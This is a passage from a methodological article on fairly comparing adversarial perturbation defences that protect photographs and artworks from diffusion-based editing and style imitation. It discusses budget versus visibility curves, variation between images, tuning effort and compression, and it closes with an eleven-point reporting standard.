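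Matching by effect has the same difficulty. In Gu and colleagues' comparison of ten protections on Stable Diffusion 3, Mist ranks third by the LPIPS between edits of the clean and protected images, but last by the share of edits that two AI judges considered failed or badly degraded (56%).

### Two curves that cross

Researchers can run each method at several budgets and plot its effect against its visibility, instead of relying on a single setting. For example, they could measure visibility as the LPIPS between the original and protected photographs, and effect as the share of edits that fail.

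| Budget | LPIPS, method A | Failed edits, method A | LPIPS, method B | Failed edits, method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.04 | 40% | 0.02 | 10% |
| 8/255 | 0.12 | 60% | 0.06 | 40% |
| 12/255 | 0.20 | 68% | 0.12 | 70% |
| 16/255 | 0.28 | 72% | 0.20 | 84% |

A paper that tested only at 8/255 would name A the winner by 20 points, and one that tested only at 16/255 would name B the winner by 12. Joining each method's points with straight lines gives its effect at any visibility in between:

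| LPIPS | Failed edits, method A | Failed edits, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.08 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.12 | 60% | 70% |
| 0.20 | 68% | 84% |

The curves cross at an LPIPS of 0.08. A suits an owner who wants a fainter perturbation than that, and B suits one who accepts a more visible one. A's lead at 8/255 comes from images with twice the LPIPS of B's. At A's LPIPS of 0.12, B would stop more edits than A, by ten points.

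Comparing the defences at equal effectiveness leads to the same advice. To stop 40% of edits, A needs an LPIPS of 0.04 and B needs 0.06. To stop 70%, A needs 0.24 and B needs 0.12.

If one curve lies above the other everywhere, the same defence wins at every level of visibility. A different defence could still win if the researchers used another score on either axis.

### A lead that survives equal visibility

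Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, compared their method, SRIM, with earlier protections at equal budget and at equal visibility. SRIM protects full-size photographs, which editors shrink by an unknown factor before using them. The score is the LPIPS distance between the edits of the clean and protected photographs, at whichever of three shrinking factors gives the weakest protection. The results are for 40 photographs and the editor FLUX.2-klein.

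| Held equal | SRIM | Best published rival |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 4/255 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| LPIPS of 0.10 between original and protected photograph | 0.341 | 0.159 |

SRIM scores 2.4 times as high as its best rival at equal budget and 2.1 times as high at equal visibility. The equal-budget comparison somewhat overstated its lead, because its photographs had an LPIPS of 0.207 at 4/255, the highest of any method. SRIM at 2/255 also scores higher (0.336) than any published rival at 8/255 (at most 0.246), with a PSNR about ten decibels higher. Since it is both stronger and less visible in that comparison, it is ahead even without matching budget or visibility, at least by these scores.

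The ranking of the rival defences may be less certain. At 4/255, Mist leads PhotoGuard by 0.166 to 0.144, but its photographs have an LPIPS of 0.153, compared with 0.067 for PhotoGuard. PhotoGuard could well be better if the changes were equally visible.

Guo and colleagues gave every method the same number of optimisation steps. They also gave the rival methods a standard remedy for images being shrunk by an unknown amount: averaging the perturbation's effect over random scales while computing it. SRIM instead concentrates on the scale where protection is currently weakest. A version of SRIM that used plain averaging scored 0.360, so most of SRIM's lead over Mist comes from optimising the change in the output of the editor's image encoder, and the rest comes from searching for the weakest scale.

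### An order that depends on the operating point

Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, call comparisons at a fixed budget "inherently unfair" because different methods produce differently structured perturbations. Their method, also called VETO, makes an editor's attention to the photograph less selective, whereas DeContext, its closest rival, tries to reduce how much attention the photograph receives. The team ran each method at five budgets from 4/255 to 32/255, and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged whether each edit had succeeded.

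On the editor FLUX.2, VETO blocked more edits than DeContext and altered the images less. Over 300 test edits, VETO at 4/255 let 3.3% succeed with an LPIPS of 0.054, while DeContext at 32/255 let 31.3% succeed with an LPIPS of 0.223. On another editor, FIBO-Edit, the better defence depends on what is held equal. That comparison covers 150 edits that change something within the original scene.

| Method and budget | Successful edits, AI judge | Successful edits, human raters | LPIPS | PSNR |
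|---|---|---|---|---|
| VETO, 12/255 | 5.3% | 12.7% | 0.27 | 27.9 |
| DeContext, 12/255 | 10.0% | – | 0.22 | 30.8 |
| DeContext, 16/255 | 5.3% | 20.0% | 0.25 | 29.6 |

At an equal budget, VETO lets fewer edits succeed than DeContext does. At the setting where the AI judge rates the two methods equally effective, DeContext's images are closer to the originals by both LPIPS and PSNR, despite its larger budget. But human raters counted more successful edits for DeContext at that setting, so by their judgement the methods weren't equally effective. The gaps are also small, and the difference between 10.0% and 5.3% is seven edits, which could be chance.

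Grebe and colleagues needed one budget per method for their main table. For each one, they chose the budget with the lowest value of

D = √(LPIPS² + (success rate with protection / success rate without)²)

D is the distance from the ideal point, where the perturbation is invisible and no edit succeeds. Giving each method its own best budget is fairer than imposing one budget on all of them. But the formula gives an LPIPS of 0.1 the same weight as failing to block a tenth of the edits that would otherwise succeed, and nothing about LPIPS justifies treating the two as equal.

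The weight given to LPIPS relative to success rate can change which defence scores better. On FIBO-Edit and a collection called AnyEdit, VETO's chosen setting has an LPIPS of 0.24 and a relative success rate of 0.23, while DeContext's has 0.28 and 0.16. DeContext has the better (lower) D, 0.324 to VETO's 0.334. If LPIPS counted double, VETO would score better, with 0.53 to DeContext's 0.58.

This method of selection can also only choose among the budgets tested. On FLUX.2, selecting by D gave the smallest tested budget for VETO and, on their own benchmark, the largest for DeContext, so either method might do better outside the tested range. This is a reason to publish the whole curve, as Grebe and colleagues do, and to treat the selected points as examples.

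### When the budgets are not comparable

Some tools have no norm budget to match. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, three tools that artists can use against style imitation. They ran Mist and Anti-DreamBooth at 8/255 but couldn't do the same with Glaze, because it limits LPIPS, which doesn't cap the change to any single pixel. The limit is also soft, meaning the program penalises larger distances without forbidding them, and the software is closed, with only three strength settings.

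They chose the strongest setting and judged by eye that Glaze's images looked no more perturbed than the others. If Glaze's perturbations were actually fainter, ranking the three tools would be unfair to Glaze.

Hönig and colleagues could instead have run Glaze first and then adjusted the budgets of Mist and Anti-DreamBooth until their changes to the images were as visible as Glaze's. Glaze is a closed program, but anyone can measure the images it produces. LPIPS would be a poor measure of visibility here because Glaze optimises it. A side-by-side test with viewers would be better, or at least a second score that none of the tools uses.

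Their main conclusion doesn't depend on ranking the defences. They asked people to compare imitations made from protected art with imitations made from unprotected art, so a score of 50% means that the protection made no difference. After an imitator added noise to the protected pictures and enlarged them with a public tool, the median score was above 40% for all three defences. Each defence is compared with its own unprotected baseline, so the weakness of one doesn't depend on the settings of another. A higher perturbation budget might still have helped Mist or Anti-DreamBooth.

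Other researchers deliberately use unequal budgets. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, compute one perturbation that people can add to any photograph. They report that, under a tighter budget, its protection is competitive with or better than that of methods that tailor the perturbation to each image. Their comparison includes FastProtect, which saves time by using perturbations computed in advance.

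Whether a gap in budgets is fair depends on the resulting images. Suppose a new method runs at 10/255 and FastProtect at 22/255. If both changed every pixel value by the full limit, their PSNRs would be 28.1 and 21.3 dB, and the stronger perturbation would give FastProtect a large advantage. A win for the new method would then be more convincing than a win at equal budgets.

But researchers may also need to give a method a larger limit to make its changes as visible as a rival's, because a method that holds back in smooth areas seldom reaches its limit. To match the PSNR of a method that changes every pixel by its full limit of 10/255, FastProtect would need a root-mean-square change of 10 levels, or 45% of its own limit. If the two methods' measured scores agree, the unequal limits are fair. If FastProtect's images score much worse, it looks needlessly conspicuous in the table, since a smaller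 limit might have protected as well. If they score better, the new method has the advantage despite its smaller limit.

A universal perturbation adds the same pattern to clear sky as to foliage, so its visibility may vary more between photographs than that of a perturbation tailored to each image. The budget doesn't show this disadvantage, so a fair comparison needs measured visibility for individual images as well as the average.

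### What averages hide

An artist wants to know whether their own picture is protected. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* tested six methods at nine strengths on 300 artworks. Five raters helped set a threshold at which about half of the generated pictures no longer showed the artist's style or were too distorted to use.

When every artwork was protected with the same method at the same strength, and the average LPIPS was at most 0.15, the style score CSD fell below the threshold for adequate protection for 17.8% of the artworks. Among the hardest quarter to protect, the share was 48.4%, which implies about 8% for the rest. An artist relying on the overall figure would expect a better than four in five chance of adequate protection, but for a difficult picture the chance is about even.

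Luck in fine-tuning the generator explains only part of this variation. Protection varied 1.6 to 1.9 times as much between artworks as between random seeds. Artworks that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others, though the best method differed between artworks. Hönig and colleagues also found that protection varied greatly between the ten artists they studied.

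*How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* then used a short trial to predict what each artwork needed and chose the method and strength to match. At the same average LPIPS, the share below the threshold fell to 3.8% overall and 3.0% in the hardest quarter. When the comparison instead required 90% of artworks to pass, the average LPIPS was 0.110 with tailored protection and 0.225 with a single recipe.

The average LPIPS also doesn't show how distortion varies between artworks. Tailoring gives easy artworks fainter perturbations and hard ones stronger perturbations, so hard artworks are better protected but more distorted. Limiting LPIPS to 0.25 for every artwork is stricter than limiting the average, and tailoring still left the fewest artworks below the threshold under that limit.

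The choice of effect score can also change how strategies rank at an equal pass rate. One simpler strategy predicts the right recipe from a general numerical description of the artwork, and another gives every artwork the strongest perturbation that stays under a common LPIPS limit. The predicting strategy needs a lower average LPIPS than the limit strategy when the effect is measured with CSD (0.120 against 0.135), but a higher one when it is measured with ArtSim, another style score (0.120 against 0.090).

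Results can also differ between repeated runs. In *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) trained a generator to keep disrupting edits of protected images even after an attacker retrains it. After such an attack, the disruption score, measured as the LPIPS between edits, was 0.622 in one run and 0.495 in a second. One of the 100 test images was never protected. They note that the score can't distinguish the intended pattern from an edit that has dissolved into texture.

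### Equal effort and equal conditions

A method's curve depends on how well the researchers ran it. Grebe and colleagues gave every method 100 optimisation steps in their main comparison, although DeContext's released version uses 800. They tested the effect of this difference on 30 images using FLUX.2. With 100 steps at 32/255, DeContext had an LPIPS of 0.206 and 40.0% of edits succeeded. With 800 steps at 12/255, its LPIPS was almost the same, 0.208, but only 13.3% of edits succeeded. VETO still did better, with 3.3% of edits succeeding at an LPIPS of 0.147 after 100 steps, but DeContext's shortfall was much smaller than in the main comparison.

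Two defences run for the same number of steps can need different amounts of computing. On FLUX.2, 100 steps took 70 seconds per image for VETO and almost three minutes for DeContext, and 800 steps of DeContext took over 22 minutes. A comparison can reasonably use equal steps, equal time or each developer's recommended settings, but these choices can produce different curves. More steps don't always help. On FIBO-Edit, DeContext did worse with 800 steps than with 100 at three of the five budgets.

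Grebe and colleagues also chose VETO's target layers separately for each editor, but for DeContext they kept the layers from a version written for an older editor. This may have put DeContext at a disadvantage. For EditShield, however, they used a variant that worked better than the one in its published pseudocode.

Researchers should put the same care into attacking classifier defences, adapting the attack to each defence and scoring the defence on its worst-case performance.

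The ranking of defences can even change with the editing instruction. In Gu and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 3, EditShield made 60% of edits fail when the instruction was the one used to compute the perturbation, compared with 56% for Mist and 58% for the simpler version of PhotoGuard. With new instructions, EditShield fell to 50%, while Mist rose to 66% and PhotoGuard to 67%. The results for new instructions matter more because an image's owner can't know what an attacker will type.

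Using the same random seed for the clean and protected photographs makes the score fairer, but an attacker can try several seeds and keep the best result. When Grebe and colleagues allowed five attempts per photograph, the share of photographs with at least one successful edit rose from 3.3% to 7.3% for VETO and from 31.3% to 51.7% for DeContext.

A fair comparison gives the baseline as many attempts as the attacker. Hönig and colleagues report that picking the best of four imitation methods always beats imitation from unprotected art. But the unprotected baseline had only one attempt, so some of that advantage would exist even if the protection did nothing.

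Ordinary processing can reverse a ranking. The table gives success rates on FLUX.2 as a share of the rate for unprotected photographs processed the same way.

| Method and budget | LPIPS | No processing | JPEG, quality 71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VETO, 4/255 | 0.054 | 4% | 99% |
| VETO, 16/255 | 0.382 | 1% | 87% |
| DeContext, 32/255 | 0.223 | 39% | 82% |

Without compression, VETO is far stronger than DeContext at either budget. After compression, DeContext is stronger than both versions of VETO, even the one with a higher LPIPS. Grebe and colleagues also tested versions of both methods that simulate cropping, resizing, rotation and compression while computing the perturbation. On average across those four kinds of processing, this version of VETO at 8/255 let through 31% of the edits that succeed without protection, compared with 41% for DeContext at 32/255. For JPEG alone, DeContext did better,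 letting through 43% compared with VETO's 49%. The average would therefore mislead an owner who posts pictures on a site that compresses them.

### A reporting standard

Researchers who compare defences should report or do the following:

1. Name the two images behind every similarity score, because a high SSIM is good for a protected photograph and usually bad for the edit made from it.
2. Give the resolution at which they computed each score, because Guo and colleagues' nine protections differ by only 1.3 dB in PSNR at full size but threefold in LPIPS at one megapixel.
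3. State the pixel range for both the budget and the scores, because the same number means a different change on a different scale.
4. Save the altered images as 8-bit files before testing them, because an L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 picture moves each value by a third of a level, which rounding would erase.
5. List the software, its version and its settings, including the network behind LPIPS, because programs that share a name can give different scores.
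6. Test several budgets and plot effect against visibility, because the curves of two methods can cross.
7. Show the spread across images and repeated runs, including the results for the hardest images, because a good average can hide a group that is barely protected.
8. Use identical prompts and seeds for the clean and protected images, and include prompts that played no part in computing the perturbation, because the score should measure the protection and not the generator's variation or a lucky choice of prompt.
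9. Repeat the test after resizing and compression, and process the clean images in the same way, because processing can remove a protection and can also damage an image by itself.
10. Tune rival methods with as much effort as the new one, on images kept apart from the final test, because an undertuned rival makes any new method look better.
11. Run an experiment with people, including a test for equivalence, before calling a perturbation invisible, because no computed score has a fixed value below which viewers stop noticing a change.
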